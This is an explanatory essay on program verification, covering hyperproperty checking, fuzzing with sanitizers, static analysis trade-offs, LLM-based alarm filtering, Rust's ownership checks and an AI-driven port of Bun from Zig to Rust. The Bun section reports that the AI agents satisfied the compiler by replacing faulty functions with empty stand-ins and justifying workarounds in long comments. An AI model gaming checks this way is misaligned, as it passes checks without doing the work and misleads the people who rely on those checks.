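
One run of the combined program contains two runs of the original. If the estimate leaks the fraud list, some run of the combined program will fail the final check, which is an ordinary safety violation. A proof tool can try to show that this never happens, and a fuzzer can search for a run that fails. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification (2009)* describes how the same method works for timing, once the program records what an observer could learn from the timing. For the password check, the programmer could add a variable that counts comparisons, treat it as a public output, and require the count to be the same in both runs whenever both passwords differ from the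 guess.

Clarkson and Schneider generalize this to k copies. If a program violates a k-safety hyperproperty, at most k finite, partial runs are enough to show it. They prove that checking such a property of a program is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. For example, a system might split a secret into five shares, all of which are needed to recover it. A program that output a different share in each of five runs would reveal the secret, so a checker needs five copies to detect this.

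Checking the copies takes more computation than checking the original program. If the original has a million possible states, two copies have up to a trillion combinations. *Property Directed Self Composition* (Shemer, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2019) shows that the order in which the copies take their steps also matters. The paper's example program inserts a secret number into a list. One loop counts upward until it finds the right position. Stopping there would reveal something about the secret, so a second loop continues counting to the end of the list.

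If two copies of a program with different secrets always run in step, one leaves the first loop earlier, and their counters disagree for a while. The checking tool then needs a more complicated proof that the counters agree at the end. The proof is simple if the copy that leaves first moves on to its second loop while the other waits, because the two counters can then rise together. But the tool has to find that schedule, and the time for a naive search grows as 2^(2^n), where n is the number of yes-or-no facts the tool tracks about the copies. The example uses eight such facts, which gives 2^256. Shemer and colleagues reduced the growth to 2^O(n), which is still exponential.

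### What copying the program does not reach

Some hyperproperties cannot be checked with any fixed number of copies of the system. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that can split secrets into any number of shares and must never reveal all the shares of any secret. A checker with five copies would miss the leak of a secret split into six shares. Another example is a limit on the average response time over all runs. Enough fast runs could bring the average down however slow the observed runs are, so no finite set of partial runs can show that the system violates the limit.

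Random choices can make the simple comparison report a leak where none exists. Suppose the site ignores the fraud list and picks "2 days" or "3 days" at random. Two runs can then give different replies. Generalized noninterference avoids this false alarm by requiring that, for any two traces t₁ and t₂, the program has a third trace t₃ with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public inputs and outputs of t₂. Whatever a customer sees could then have happened with any fraud list.

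To refute this requirement, a checker has to show that no suitable third run exists, and observing more runs cannot do that. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) therefore treats the check as a game. One player builds the given runs step by step, and the other tries to build the required run in response. If the second player has a strategy that always wins, the program satisfies the requirement. The second player may need to know what the first will do later, so the method also lets the second player choose which copy of the program moves next, and wait for the information. The paper's tool verified a small example of this kind within seconds. Schneider's *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* instead extends self-composition to a larger class of properties that includes the known security conditions.

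Generalized noninterference also allows some leaks, because it restricts which outputs are possible but not how likely they are. A site that tells suspects "3 days" 99% of the time and trusted customers "2 days" 99% of the time would satisfy it, even though a single reply would be strong evidence of whether a customer is on the list.

### Making memory errors visible

Memory safety violations are a large class of security flaws that is much easier to test for. A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use. Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Information Flow* explains that this is a safety property, so a violation always shows up in a finite part of a single run. The test still has to monitor memory accesses, because a C program can read past the end of an array, pick up whatever data lies there, and carry on normally.

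A memory sanitizer stops a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. AddressSanitizer, a widely used tool from Google, adds a check before each memory access during compilation. It surrounds blocks of memory with forbidden zones and marks freed memory as forbidden for a time. The program runs at roughly half speed, but many errors that would otherwise pass unnoticed cause a crash and a report of where they occurred, so a fuzzer can find them.

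The Heartbleed vulnerability in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic, shows how much difference this makes. In a feature called the heartbeat, one computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back to show that the connection is alive. OpenSSL copied the stated number of bytes into its reply without checking that the message was that long. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive about 64 kilobytes from the server's memory, which could include passwords or the private key that protected the site's traffic.

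OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012, after another developer had reviewed it. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently, and it became public in April 2014. The fix compares the stated length with the length received and discards messages that are too short.

Unlike the shop's ownership rule, this requirement was written down. The published heartbeat standard requires programs to discard a message whose stated length is too large. An ordinary test with a correct length would pass, but one test with a false length would have exposed the flaw, because the program would have replied when it should not have. A reviewer could have found the flaw by asking where the length came from, and a language that checks every array access would have blocked the read.

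Fuzzing with a sanitizer would also have found Heartbleed. In 2015, the journalist Hanno Böck ran a coverage-guided fuzzer with AddressSanitizer on a vulnerable version of OpenSSL and found the bug in about six hours, though he had the advantage of knowing it was there. His experiment also shows why sanitizers are useful for finding leaks. AddressSanitizer detected the read past the end of the message in a single run, so nobody had to compare runs with different passwords in memory.

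In 2016, partly in response to Heartbleed, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes free software. Google says that by May 2025 the service had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects. These figures are strong evidence that automatic testing can find security flaws on a large scale, but they do not show how many remain.

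Finding the remaining bugs takes more and more computing power. Böhme and Falk's *Fuzzing* draws on more than four years of computing time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But each additional bug found within the same 24 hours may require twice as many machines. At that rate, a team that starts with one machine would need 32 to find five more bugs and about a thousand to find ten more. Many inputs trigger the early bugs, so the fuzzer keeps rediscovering them while it searches for rarer ones.

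This helps defenders somewhat, because an attacker with the same fuzzer and a similar budget will mostly find bugs that the developers could already have found and fixed. An attacker with a better tool may find bugs that the developers could not. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, a blog post from a company with a commercial interest in the subject, argues that a decade of continuous automated analysis has not exhausted OpenSSL's flaws, and that each improvement in tools exposes flaws that earlier tools could not reach. Böhme and Falk's experiments held the fuzzer fixed, so their results don't show how many more flaws a new kind of tool would find.

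## How static analysis trades missed flaws against false alarms

A fuzzer can report a crash only after finding an input that causes it. Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can cover inputs that a fuzzer would never reach. To do this, it has to work from a simplified version of the program, so some of the failures it reports cannot happen in the real one.

### Following values through a program

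Many analyzers use abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. For each variable, the analyzer tracks a description that covers many values, such as an interval from the lowest to the highest number the variable could hold, whereas an ordinary run tracks a single value. The table applies this method to a five-line program in which n is a whole number.

| Line | Code | What the analyzer works out |
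|---|---|---|
| 1 | n = a number from 0 to 10 | n is in [0, 10] |
| 2 | if n > 5: d = n − 5 | n is in [6, 10], so d is in [1, 5] |
| 3 | otherwise: d = n − 6 | n is in [0, 5], so d is in [−6, −1] |
| 4 | a = 100 / (n + 1) | n + 1 is in [1, 11], so the division is safe |
| 5 | b = 100 / d | d is in [−6, 5], so this may divide by zero |

The result for line 4 is a proof that covers every input, but the result for line 5 is a false alarm. In the real program, d is always at least 1 or at most −1, so it is never zero. But where the two branches meet, the analyzer keeps only the smallest interval that covers both, which contains zero.

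An analyzer that kept the two ranges apart would avoid this false alarm, but the number of cases can double at every branch, so 20 branches in a row could produce more than a million. Loops can keep the analysis from finishing. If a loop adds 1 to a counter for every order, and nothing limits the number of orders, the counter's interval grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and so on without end. Widening replaces the growing interval with [0, ∞). The analysis can then finish, but any later check that needs an upper limit on the counter will raise an alarm.

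Taint tracking uses a much simpler description, which records only whether an outsider could have influenced a value. Somebody first lists the sources where untrusted data enters the program, the sinks where it could do harm, and the sanitizers that make it harmless. For the version of the invoice endpoint that is open to SQL injection, the analysis works like this:

1. The program reads the invoice number from the web request. That is a source, so the tool marks the number as tainted.
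2. The program pastes the number into the text of a database command, so the tool marks the command as tainted too.
3. The program sends the command to the database, which is a sink. Tainted data has reached it without passing a sanitizer, and the tool raises an alarm.

If the program converts the input to an integer first, the tool treats the conversion as a sanitizer, because an integer can't contain a database command. The tool then no longer raises an alarm, even though the ownership leak remains. To catch the leak, the tool would need another rule that treats the number as safe only after an ownership check, and somebody would have to describe what such a check looks like in the shop's code.

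Untrusted data often passes through many functions on its way to a sink. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two tools that can follow such data through tens of millions of lines of code. The tools summarize what each function does and reuse the summary wherever other code calls that function. One of them, Infer, found a possible crash in OpenSSL that took 61 steps to explain. When the Facebook team looked at its bug fixes in 2017, more than half of the security fixes involved more than one function.

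### Why no analyzer can be sound, complete and sure to finish

A sound analysis reports every violation of the property it checks, and a complete analysis reports only real violations. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a tool that flags every line is sound and one that never flags anything is complete.

No tool can catch every flaw, raise no false alarms and finish on every program, even for a property as simple as "never divides by zero". The reason is the same one behind Rice's theorem. Suppose a program P contains no division, and a programmer adds a last line that divides by zero. The new program divides by zero if and only if P stops, and no general method can decide whether a program stops.

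Therefore, no analyzer can be sound, complete and certain to finish on every program. A sound analyzer that always finishes must raise a false alarm on some program that never reaches its last line. A complete analyzer that always finishes must miss some program that does reach it. An analyzer that is never wrong must run forever on some programs.

Some authors use "sound" and "complete" the other way round. Yannis Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, explains why in his lecture slides. An analysis is sound if what it reports is always true, but different tools report different things. A verifier reports that a program has no errors of some kind, so it is sound if it never misses one. A bug finder reports that a particular line is an error, so it is sound if it raises no false alarms. A tool that misses no errors is therefore sound as a verifier but complete as a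 bug finder.

### Giving up soundness on purpose

Most tools for everyday code give up soundness. Livshits and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of deliberately ignored some possible behavior. A standard example is JavaScript's "eval" command, which runs text as code. A sound analyzer would have to assume that unknown text could do anything, and could then prove very little about the rest of the program. An analyzer may instead assume that eval does nothing, unless it can work out the text in advance.

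In their manifesto, Livshits and his co-authors call an analysis "soundy" if it handles most of a language soundly and ignores a few features that experts know about. They accept this compromise but object to papers that mention the omissions only in passing, because the ignored features can be common. Very few large JavaScript programs, for example, avoid eval altogether.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* measured how often such assumptions fail in Clousot, an analyzer for Microsoft's .NET platform. The researchers listed Clousot's unsound assumptions and added code to six open-source projects to check them while the programs ran. Clousot had analyzed 33% of the methods soundly. In the others, runs broke an assumption in 2% to 26% of methods. The researchers inspected those methods by hand and found no errors that Clousot had missed as a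 result. This is reassuring about Clousot, but an untested run could still break an assumption and cause it to miss an error.

The alternative is to keep the analysis sound and restrict the code it covers. Astrée, a sound analyzer developed by the Cousots and their colleagues, targets control software of the kind used in aircraft. These programs avoid many features that make analysis imprecise, such as requesting new memory while they run. On ordinary code, a sound analyzer can overwhelm its users with alarms. *Of compiler warnings discussions* (2013), a post on the blog of Frama-C, another analyzer for C, describes an unfinished analysis of the compression library zlib that had produced many false alarms and found one extremely minor real issue.

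### Why a rare flaw produces mostly false alarms

A static analyzer can classify most code correctly even when most of its alarms are false. If a program has 10,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, an analyzer that catches 80% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones will miss 10 flaws and raise 40 real alarms and about 498 false ones. Only about 7% of its alarms are real. If a programmer needs ten minutes to judge each alarm, going through all 538 takes about 90 hours, or 2.2 hours for each real flaw found.

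The next table changes only the share of clean functions that the tool wrongly flags.

| Clean functions flagged | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Time per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 498 | 40 | 7% | 2.2 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 29% | 35 minutes |
| 0.1% | 10 | 40 | 80% | 12 minutes |

"False alarm rate" can mean the share of clean code that a tool flags or the share of its alarms that are wrong. In the first row, these are 5% and 93%. To reduce the second figure to 20%, the tool must flag no more than one clean function in a thousand. The calculation also assumes that the programmer judges every alarm correctly, but companies' experience with analyzers gives good reason to doubt this.

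### What happened when companies used analyzers

Coverity started selling a static bug finder in 2002. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, write that when more than 30% of the reports were false, people started to ignore the tool and real bugs got lost among the false ones. The company aimed for less than 20%. When it had to choose, it usually chose raising fewer false alarms over finding more bugs. About 700 customers had licensed the tool by the end of 2009, so evidently many companies found that compromise worth paying for.

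Customers also rejected correct reports, so better analysis did not solve the problem. One programmer insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one element past the end of an array. People tended to label any report they couldn't follow as false, so Coverity dropped some kinds of analysis. For years it did not report concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. Coverity could find these errors without much difficulty, but had trouble explaining them to many users.

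Nobody complains about a missed bug until it causes trouble. A mistake in Coverity's early research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months.

Interviews with developers support Coverity's account. *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with 20 developers, all of whom thought the tools were worth using. Fourteen complained about the tools' output, including false alarms and too many warnings. Nineteen said many tools didn't explain a warning well enough for them to tell what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do. Sixteen worked at one large company, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

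Google found that its engineers often left bugs unfixed even when the warnings were correct. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a week in 2009 when hundreds of engineers worked through warnings from FindBugs, an analyzer for Java. They reviewed 3,954 of its 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

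Google now counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. It allows up to 10% of code review warnings to be effective false positives, but allows none from checks that can stop a program from compiling. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times a day. These numbers measure whether developers find the warnings useful, not whether the warnings are correct. One check received a complaint about once a week even though it was correct every time, and the complaints stopped after the team reworded the message.

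The timing of a warning can matter more than its accuracy. Facebook first ran Infer overnight on its whole Android app and assigned 20 to 30 of the resulting issues to developers, who fixed almost none of them. It then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the issues. Distefano and colleagues stress that the analysis and its false alarm rate were the same both times. Developers explained that the warnings they got during review were about code they had just written and were already thinking about.

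Facebook tolerates more false alarms when a missed flaw would do serious harm. Its taint-tracking tool, Zoncolan, checks 100 million lines of server code in under 30 minutes. It comments on a code change only for categories of flaw that produce very few false alarms, and sends less certain alarms to security engineers. Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outsiders. Facebook knew of about 11 vulnerabilities that Zoncolan had missed despite having a rule for that kind of flaw. That count excludes flaws for which Zoncolan had no rule and those nobody had found.

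### Tests on known flaws

Researchers measure what analyzers miss by running them on code with known flaws. Esposito, Falaschi and Falessi (2024), in *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools*, used a synthetic Java codebase and found that the tools' alarms were mostly correct, contrary to the usual complaint, but that the tools detected only a tiny range of vulnerabilities. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, criticized the use of synthetic code because planted vulnerabilities lack the complexity of real ones. The low rate of false alarms may therefore not hold for real programs.

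A harder test uses real vulnerabilities and the same code after the repair. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran this test on nearly 20,000 cases in C and C++, about half of them vulnerable. Semgrep, a popular tool that searches code for patterns, flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the repaired ones. It still had the highest F1 score, at 0.48. F1 combines the share of flaws a tool finds with the share of its alarms that are real, and tossing a coin for each case would have scored about 0.5.

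The tool can still be useful despite this, because the test is quite specific. A repair may change only a line or two, so a rule that flags a risky function will often flag it both before and after the repair. Such an alarm can direct a reviewer to code that deserves attention, but the reviewer has to work out whether the flaw is there.

Analyzers miss many flaws because no rule covers them. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) cites earlier research showing that most missed defects are either outside the analyzers' existing rules or specific to one application area. The shop's ownership rule is specific to its application area.

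Academic work on new tools gives little evidence about real attacks. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 static analyzers for security and found that only 29 (11.8%) were reported to have detected even one vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. Researchers tested nearly all of the tools on their own benchmarks, so the published success rates are hard to compare.

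### Language models that filter alarms

Much of a person's work in the base-rate example is reading false alarms, and language models can do some of it. The model receives an alarm with the surrounding code and judges whether the failure could happen. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested this on 433 alarms from advertising software at the Chinese company Tencent. People had classified 328 of the alarms as false and 105 as real. Methods that combined a language model with further static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping a high share of the real ones. The test covered only three common kinds of bug, and it is unclear how well these methods would work on flaws that depend on an unwritten rule.

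The main danger in filtering security warnings is discarding a real flaw. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which general-purpose coding agents removed most of the false alarms from security analyzers but risked suppressing real vulnerabilities. It also notes that leaked data had inflated the results of some older machine-learning filters, because their training data in effect included some of the test answers.

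Suppose a filter in the base-rate example removes 96% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones. The programmer now has 56 alarms to read instead of 538, and 36 of them are real. The work falls from 90 hours to about nine, but the number of missed vulnerable functions rises from 10 to 14. The filter is well worth using if the bugs only cause an occasional error page, but it may not be if any of the four additional missed flaws would expose every customer's invoices.

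Measuring the share of real flaws that a filter discards requires a test with many real flaws. If a test contains only ten and the filter keeps nine, its true rate of keeping real flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Researchers also have to decide which alarms are real. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) tested CodeQL, a widely used analyzer from GitHub, on 167 vulnerable versions of Java projects. The study counted an alarm as real only if it led to the code behind the project's recorded vulnerability, so some of the "false" alarms may have pointed to other bugs.

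People discard warnings too, and seldom go back to check. Developers can suppress an analyzer's warnings about a particular place in the code. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) cites evidence that 50.8% of these suppressions no longer have any effect because the code has changed, though they could still hide a real vulnerability that appears there later.

### Language models that write the rules

A filter cannot recover a flaw that the analyzer never reported. To find such flaws, the analyzer needs new rules, and writing them takes expertise in both security and program analysis. A language model can write a rule once instead of searching the whole codebase itself, and a conventional analyzer can then apply that rule to millions of lines with little compute.

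*QLCoder* (Wang, 2025) describes a system that turns the public record of a known vulnerability into a CodeQL rule. A rule succeeds if it flags the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one, which is the distinction Semgrep failed to make. QLCoder succeeded for 53.4% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 10% for Claude Code, the Anthropic coding agent it is built on, when used alone. The new rules had an F1 score of 0.7, compared with 0.073 for CodeQL's general rules, but this comparison favors QLCoder because it wrote each rule for a flaw that somebody had already found and described.

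*KNighter* (2025) reports a better test of whether such rules find new flaws. Its system used past repairs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to write rules that find similar mistakes elsewhere in the kernel. AI agents sorted the resulting reports and refined rules that raised false alarms. The rules found 92 previously unknown vulnerabilities that had been in the kernel for an average of 4.3 years. Kernel developers had confirmed 77 of them and fixed 57 by the time the paper appeared.

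## Type systems and memory-safe languages as checkers of generated code

A static analyzer must handle code that programmers have already written. A language with a strict type system rejects code that its checker cannot verify, so the programmer must rewrite it. Astrée's developers got a sound analysis by limiting it to aircraft-style control software, and a strictly typed language similarly limits what all its users can write.

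A type checker assigns each expression a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and rejects the program if an operation would receive a type it doesn't accept. It needs no test inputs, usually finishes in seconds or minutes, and covers every path through the code. The guarantee it provides is called type soundness. The computer scientist Robin Milner summed it up in 1978 by writing that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong", meaning they cannot commit any of a fixed list of errors, such as calling a number as if it were a function.

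Proofs of type soundness usually have two parts. Progress means that a well-typed program either has finished or can take another step. Preservation means that each step leaves the program well-typed. Together they imply that the program never reaches an operation that the language leaves undefined, though it may still run forever or print the wrong answer.

Since Rice's theorem applies here too, a sound type checker that always finishes must reject some harmless programs. For example, most would reject code that adds 1 to the result of "if 2 > 1 then 5, otherwise the word five", even though the result is always 5. Unlike Coverity's customers, the programmer can't ignore the complaint, because the program won't compile. Some popular type systems give up soundness. For example, a program in TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, can pass the checker and still hit a type error when it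 runs.

Types capture little of what a program is meant to do. The invoice endpoint's 16-bit number is a valid type, and a function that adds 20% tax by multiplying the price by 0.2 instead of 1.2 still takes a number and returns one. Programmers can use types to enforce some rules of this sort. The shop could define a "checked invoice number" type that only one function can create, after looking up the owner, and make the database code accept only that type. The compiler would then reject any endpoint that skipped the check. But someone has to think of the rule first, and the compiler won't detect the error if the function checks the owner against the wrong customer.

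### Ownership and borrowing in Rust

Memory safety is a property that types can largely guarantee. In C, programmers decide when to free memory and can get it wrong. Java and JavaScript leave this to a garbage collector, which frees memory while the program runs once nothing can reach it. Rust has no garbage collector, and relies on its compiler to reject unsafe uses of memory. Here is a program that it rejects:

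```rust
let invoice = String::from("Invoice 1041: 250 euros");
let total = &invoice[14..];
drop(invoice);
println!("{}", total);
```

The first line creates a text string, which the variable "invoice" owns. The second borrows the end of that string, "250 euros", without copying it. The third passes the string to "drop", which frees its memory, and the fourth tries to print the total from that freed memory, an error called a use-after-free. A C compiler would accept the equivalent program, which might print the right total, nonsense, or part of another customer's invoice that now occupies the same memory. Attackers who control what is stored there can sometimes take over the program.

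Rust's compiler rejects the third line because the fourth line uses "total", which still borrows from "invoice". If the programmer swaps the last two lines, the program compiles. Every value has one owner, the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope, and no borrow may outlast the value. A borrowed value may have either any number of readers or a single writer at a time. Without this rule, one part of a program could add to a list, causing it to move in memory, while another part was still reading from the old address.

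The compiler checks each function separately and relies on what other functions declare about their borrows, so it doesn't need to trace a path as long as the 61-step one in Infer's OpenSSL report. It also rejects some safe code. For example, a programmer can't directly borrow two different elements of a list for writing at the same time, because the compiler treats both as borrows of the whole list.

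Rust has "unsafe" blocks for operations the compiler can't verify as safe. Inside one, the programmer can follow raw pointers, which are memory addresses with no ownership information, and call functions whose safety the compiler can't check, including those in C libraries. The compiler's other checks still apply. However, a mistake inside an unsafe block can corrupt memory that ordinary code uses, so the damage may appear in distant code that contains no unsafe block.

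Rust's standard library uses unsafe code internally, so the guarantee for safe programs depends on that code being correct. In 2018, Ralf Jung, Jacques-Henri Jourdan, Robbert Krebbers and Derek Dreyer published RustBelt, a machine-checked proof that safe programs in a formal model of a realistic subset of Rust have no memory errors or data races. A data race occurs when parts of a program access the same memory at once without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. RustBelt also sets out what must be proved about a library with unsafe code so that any safe program can use it and keep the guarantee. The researchers completed such proofs for several standard libraries and found a mistake in the library code for locks, but most libraries with unsafe code have no such proof.

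Programmers can test unsafe code with Miri, a tool that runs a Rust program step by step and reports forbidden memory operations. According to Miri's documentation, a report means the code is definitely unsound, but a clean run covers only that execution. Programmers checking unsafe blocks therefore face the usual limits of testing.

### What happened to Android's vulnerabilities

The best field data comes from Android, Google's phone operating system, where programmers increasingly write new low-level code in Rust instead of C or C++. According to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), memory safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports a share below 20% for the first time. The yearly number of memory safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall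 simply because other flaws became more common.

Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also compares the density of memory safety vulnerabilities in Rust with that in C and C++. Google has found one potential vulnerability of this kind in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. He puts the historical figure for C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines and calls the difference a more than 1,000-fold reduction.

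An estimate based on a single flaw is very uncertain. If such flaws turn up at random, the true rate could be as high as about 1.1 per million lines, at 95% confidence. Even that is some 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

The age of the code might explain part of the difference. Attackers and researchers have had many more years to search Android's C and C++ than its Rust, so more of the Rust flaws may be undiscovered. The C and C++ baseline may also be high, because Google's 2022 post gives a density above one flaw per thousand lines for "many" components, citing media, Bluetooth and NFC, which handle untrusted data and attract a lot of scrutiny. But new code tends to have more flaws than old code that people have been repairing for years, which would raise Rust's flaw density. I doubt these factors explain anything close to a 900-fold difference,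 though they make the exact ratio unreliable.

The one Rust flaw was a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, in an image library called CrabbyAVIF. Google caught it before any public release. Android's memory allocator had placed forbidden zones around the block, so the overflow caused a crash that helped engineers find it. About 4% of Android's Rust code is inside unsafe blocks. Vander Stoep argues that if a line of unsafe Rust were as error-prone as a line of C, Google should have found far more flaws. He suggests that programmers review those blocks more carefully.

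Rust also seems to have made human review faster. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spend about 25% less time in review. Google's engineers also roll back (undo after merging) medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The lower rollback rate suggests that reviews did not get shorter just because reviewers were less careful.

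Google compared changes of similar size written by overlapping groups of its developers, but it did not randomly assign tasks to languages. A 200-line change to a ten-year-old C++ service that many other programs rely on is probably riskier than a 200-line change to a new Rust service, and matching changes by size doesn't correct for this. Programmers who choose Rust may also differ from those who don't. The review and rollback figures are therefore much weaker evidence for Rust's benefits than the fall in memory safety flaws, which the compiler is designed to prevent.

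### Letting the type checker steer the model

A type checker normally judges finished code. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, applied type rules while a model was still writing. Language models produce code one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text. After each proposed token, their method works as follows:

1. Ask whether the program so far, with the new token added, could still be completed into a well-typed program.
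2. If it could, keep the token and go on to the next.
3. If it could not, set that token's probability to zero and draw another.

An ordinary type checker can't perform the check in step 1, because nearly every half-written program is invalid. The researchers had to build a checker that tracks which variables exist, which type the next expression needs, and whether any sequence of operations could produce that type. In one example, the model CodeLlama 34B had stored a number in the variable "num" and started to pass it to a function that accepts only text. Without the constraint, the model finished the call and the program didn't compile. With the constraint, it added a conversion to text, and the program was correct.

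The experiment tested six models on TypeScript versions of two sets of short programming exercises. On average, 94% of compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, so checking syntax alone would have helped little. The table shows results for three of the models, each of which attempted 159 exercises four times. Each cell gives the figure without the constraint, then the figure with it.

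| Model | Programs that failed to compile, out of 636 | Programs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 → 44 | 29.1% → 30.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 → 28 | 41.0% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 → 2 | 79.6% → 81.8% |

Compilation errors fell by more than half, but the share of correct programs rose by only one to two and a half points, because most wrong programs were already well-typed. About 130 programs from Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the three models, failed the tests, and only 17 of those had failed to compile. The smallest model had 59 fewer compilation errors with the constraint but only about seven more correct programs, because it usually couldn't solve the exercises anyway.

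The benefit may be a little smaller than the table suggests. The researchers used the constraint only when a model's ordinary output failed to compile, so the model got a second attempt, which might have fixed some errors even without the constraint. The method also made generation 39% slower on one set of exercises and 52% slower on the other. All six models are several generations old.

Mündler and colleagues also tested showing the model its broken program and the compiler's error message and asking for a repair, as coding agents do. Without the constraint, Qwen2.5 32B got 256 of 292 broken programs to compile, but only about 191 passed the tests, so about a quarter of the repairs that compiled were still wrong. With the constraint, it got 279 to compile and about 208 to pass.

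### Translating C into Rust

Translating an old program into Rust should be a good use of the compiler as a checker, since the original program shows what the new one should do. The translation is difficult because C code doesn't record what owns each piece of memory. C2Rust, a conventional translation tool, avoids this problem by producing Rust full of unsafe blocks, so the fact that its output compiles is very little evidence of memory safety.

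Language models can try to infer the ownership. In 2024, Hasan Ferit Eniser and colleagues tested five models on translating pieces of real C and Go projects into Rust, and compared how the original and the translation behaved on the same generated inputs. The best model succeeded on 47% of the pieces. CRUST-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, is harder because models must translate 100 whole C projects into safe Rust that passes tests. The best model, OpenAI's o1, solved 15 on its first attempt. Models have improved greatly since then, and in 2026 one translated a program far larger than any in either study.

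### The Bun port

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which, as in C, the programmer must free memory. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he and the company had an interest in the port's success.

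He wanted to switch because Bun kept having use-after-free errors and memory leaks, even though his team ran its tests with AddressSanitizer on every change. The compiler rejects use-after-free errors in safe Rust. Leaks are still possible, but Rust automatically frees most memory when its owner goes out of scope.

Claude first wrote a guide for mapping Zig patterns to Rust and a table proposing how long each piece of data should live. It then translated all 1,448 files. One instance of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others saw only the change and looked for reasons it was wrong. By the early hours of 6 May the compiler was reporting about 16,000 errors, which the system divided among 64 instances. Tests came next, and Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once the whole test suite had passed on all six platforms. Most of the 11 days therefore went into getting the code to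 compile and pass the tests, although that work included a lot of rewriting.

The test suite was written in TypeScript, so it ran unchanged on both versions and could be used to check the port. On one platform it had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner puts the port's cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He read much of the code, but nobody could have read a million added lines carefully in the time the port took.

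The agents sometimes satisfied the compiler without doing the work. When told to get the code to compile, Claude replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, until Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the porting rules also forbade using raw pointers just to suppress the compiler's borrowing errors.

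Some code with memory errors also compiled. In one case, the Rust code called a C library to close a connection and then freed the connection's memory. The library closes connections a moment after the call, so it would have used the freed memory. Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer. An instance of Claude reviewing the code caught the error before the merge.

Other bugs got past the compiler. According to the blog post *slopcoding at 90k github stars*, somebody filed a report a day after the merge with a short program that failed under Miri. Random Chaos, a site that summarizes technology news, explains that a function in Bun could return a reference to freed memory, even when the code calling it contained no unsafe block. The compiler's guarantee about safe code didn't hold for Bun because one of Bun's functions broke the condition that RustBelt's proof requires.

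Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and concluded that most could be removed. In July, Sumner wrote that about 4% of the code was inside unsafe blocks, 78% of which were a single line long. Android has about the same percentage of unsafe code, but Bun may not share Android's low rate of flaws, because Bun's unsafe code is largely a mechanical translation from a language with different rules, and its programmers did not write and review each block individually. The *slopcoding* post also finds that Bun has about twice as many unsafe blocks per line as Deno, another JavaScript runtime written partly in Rust.

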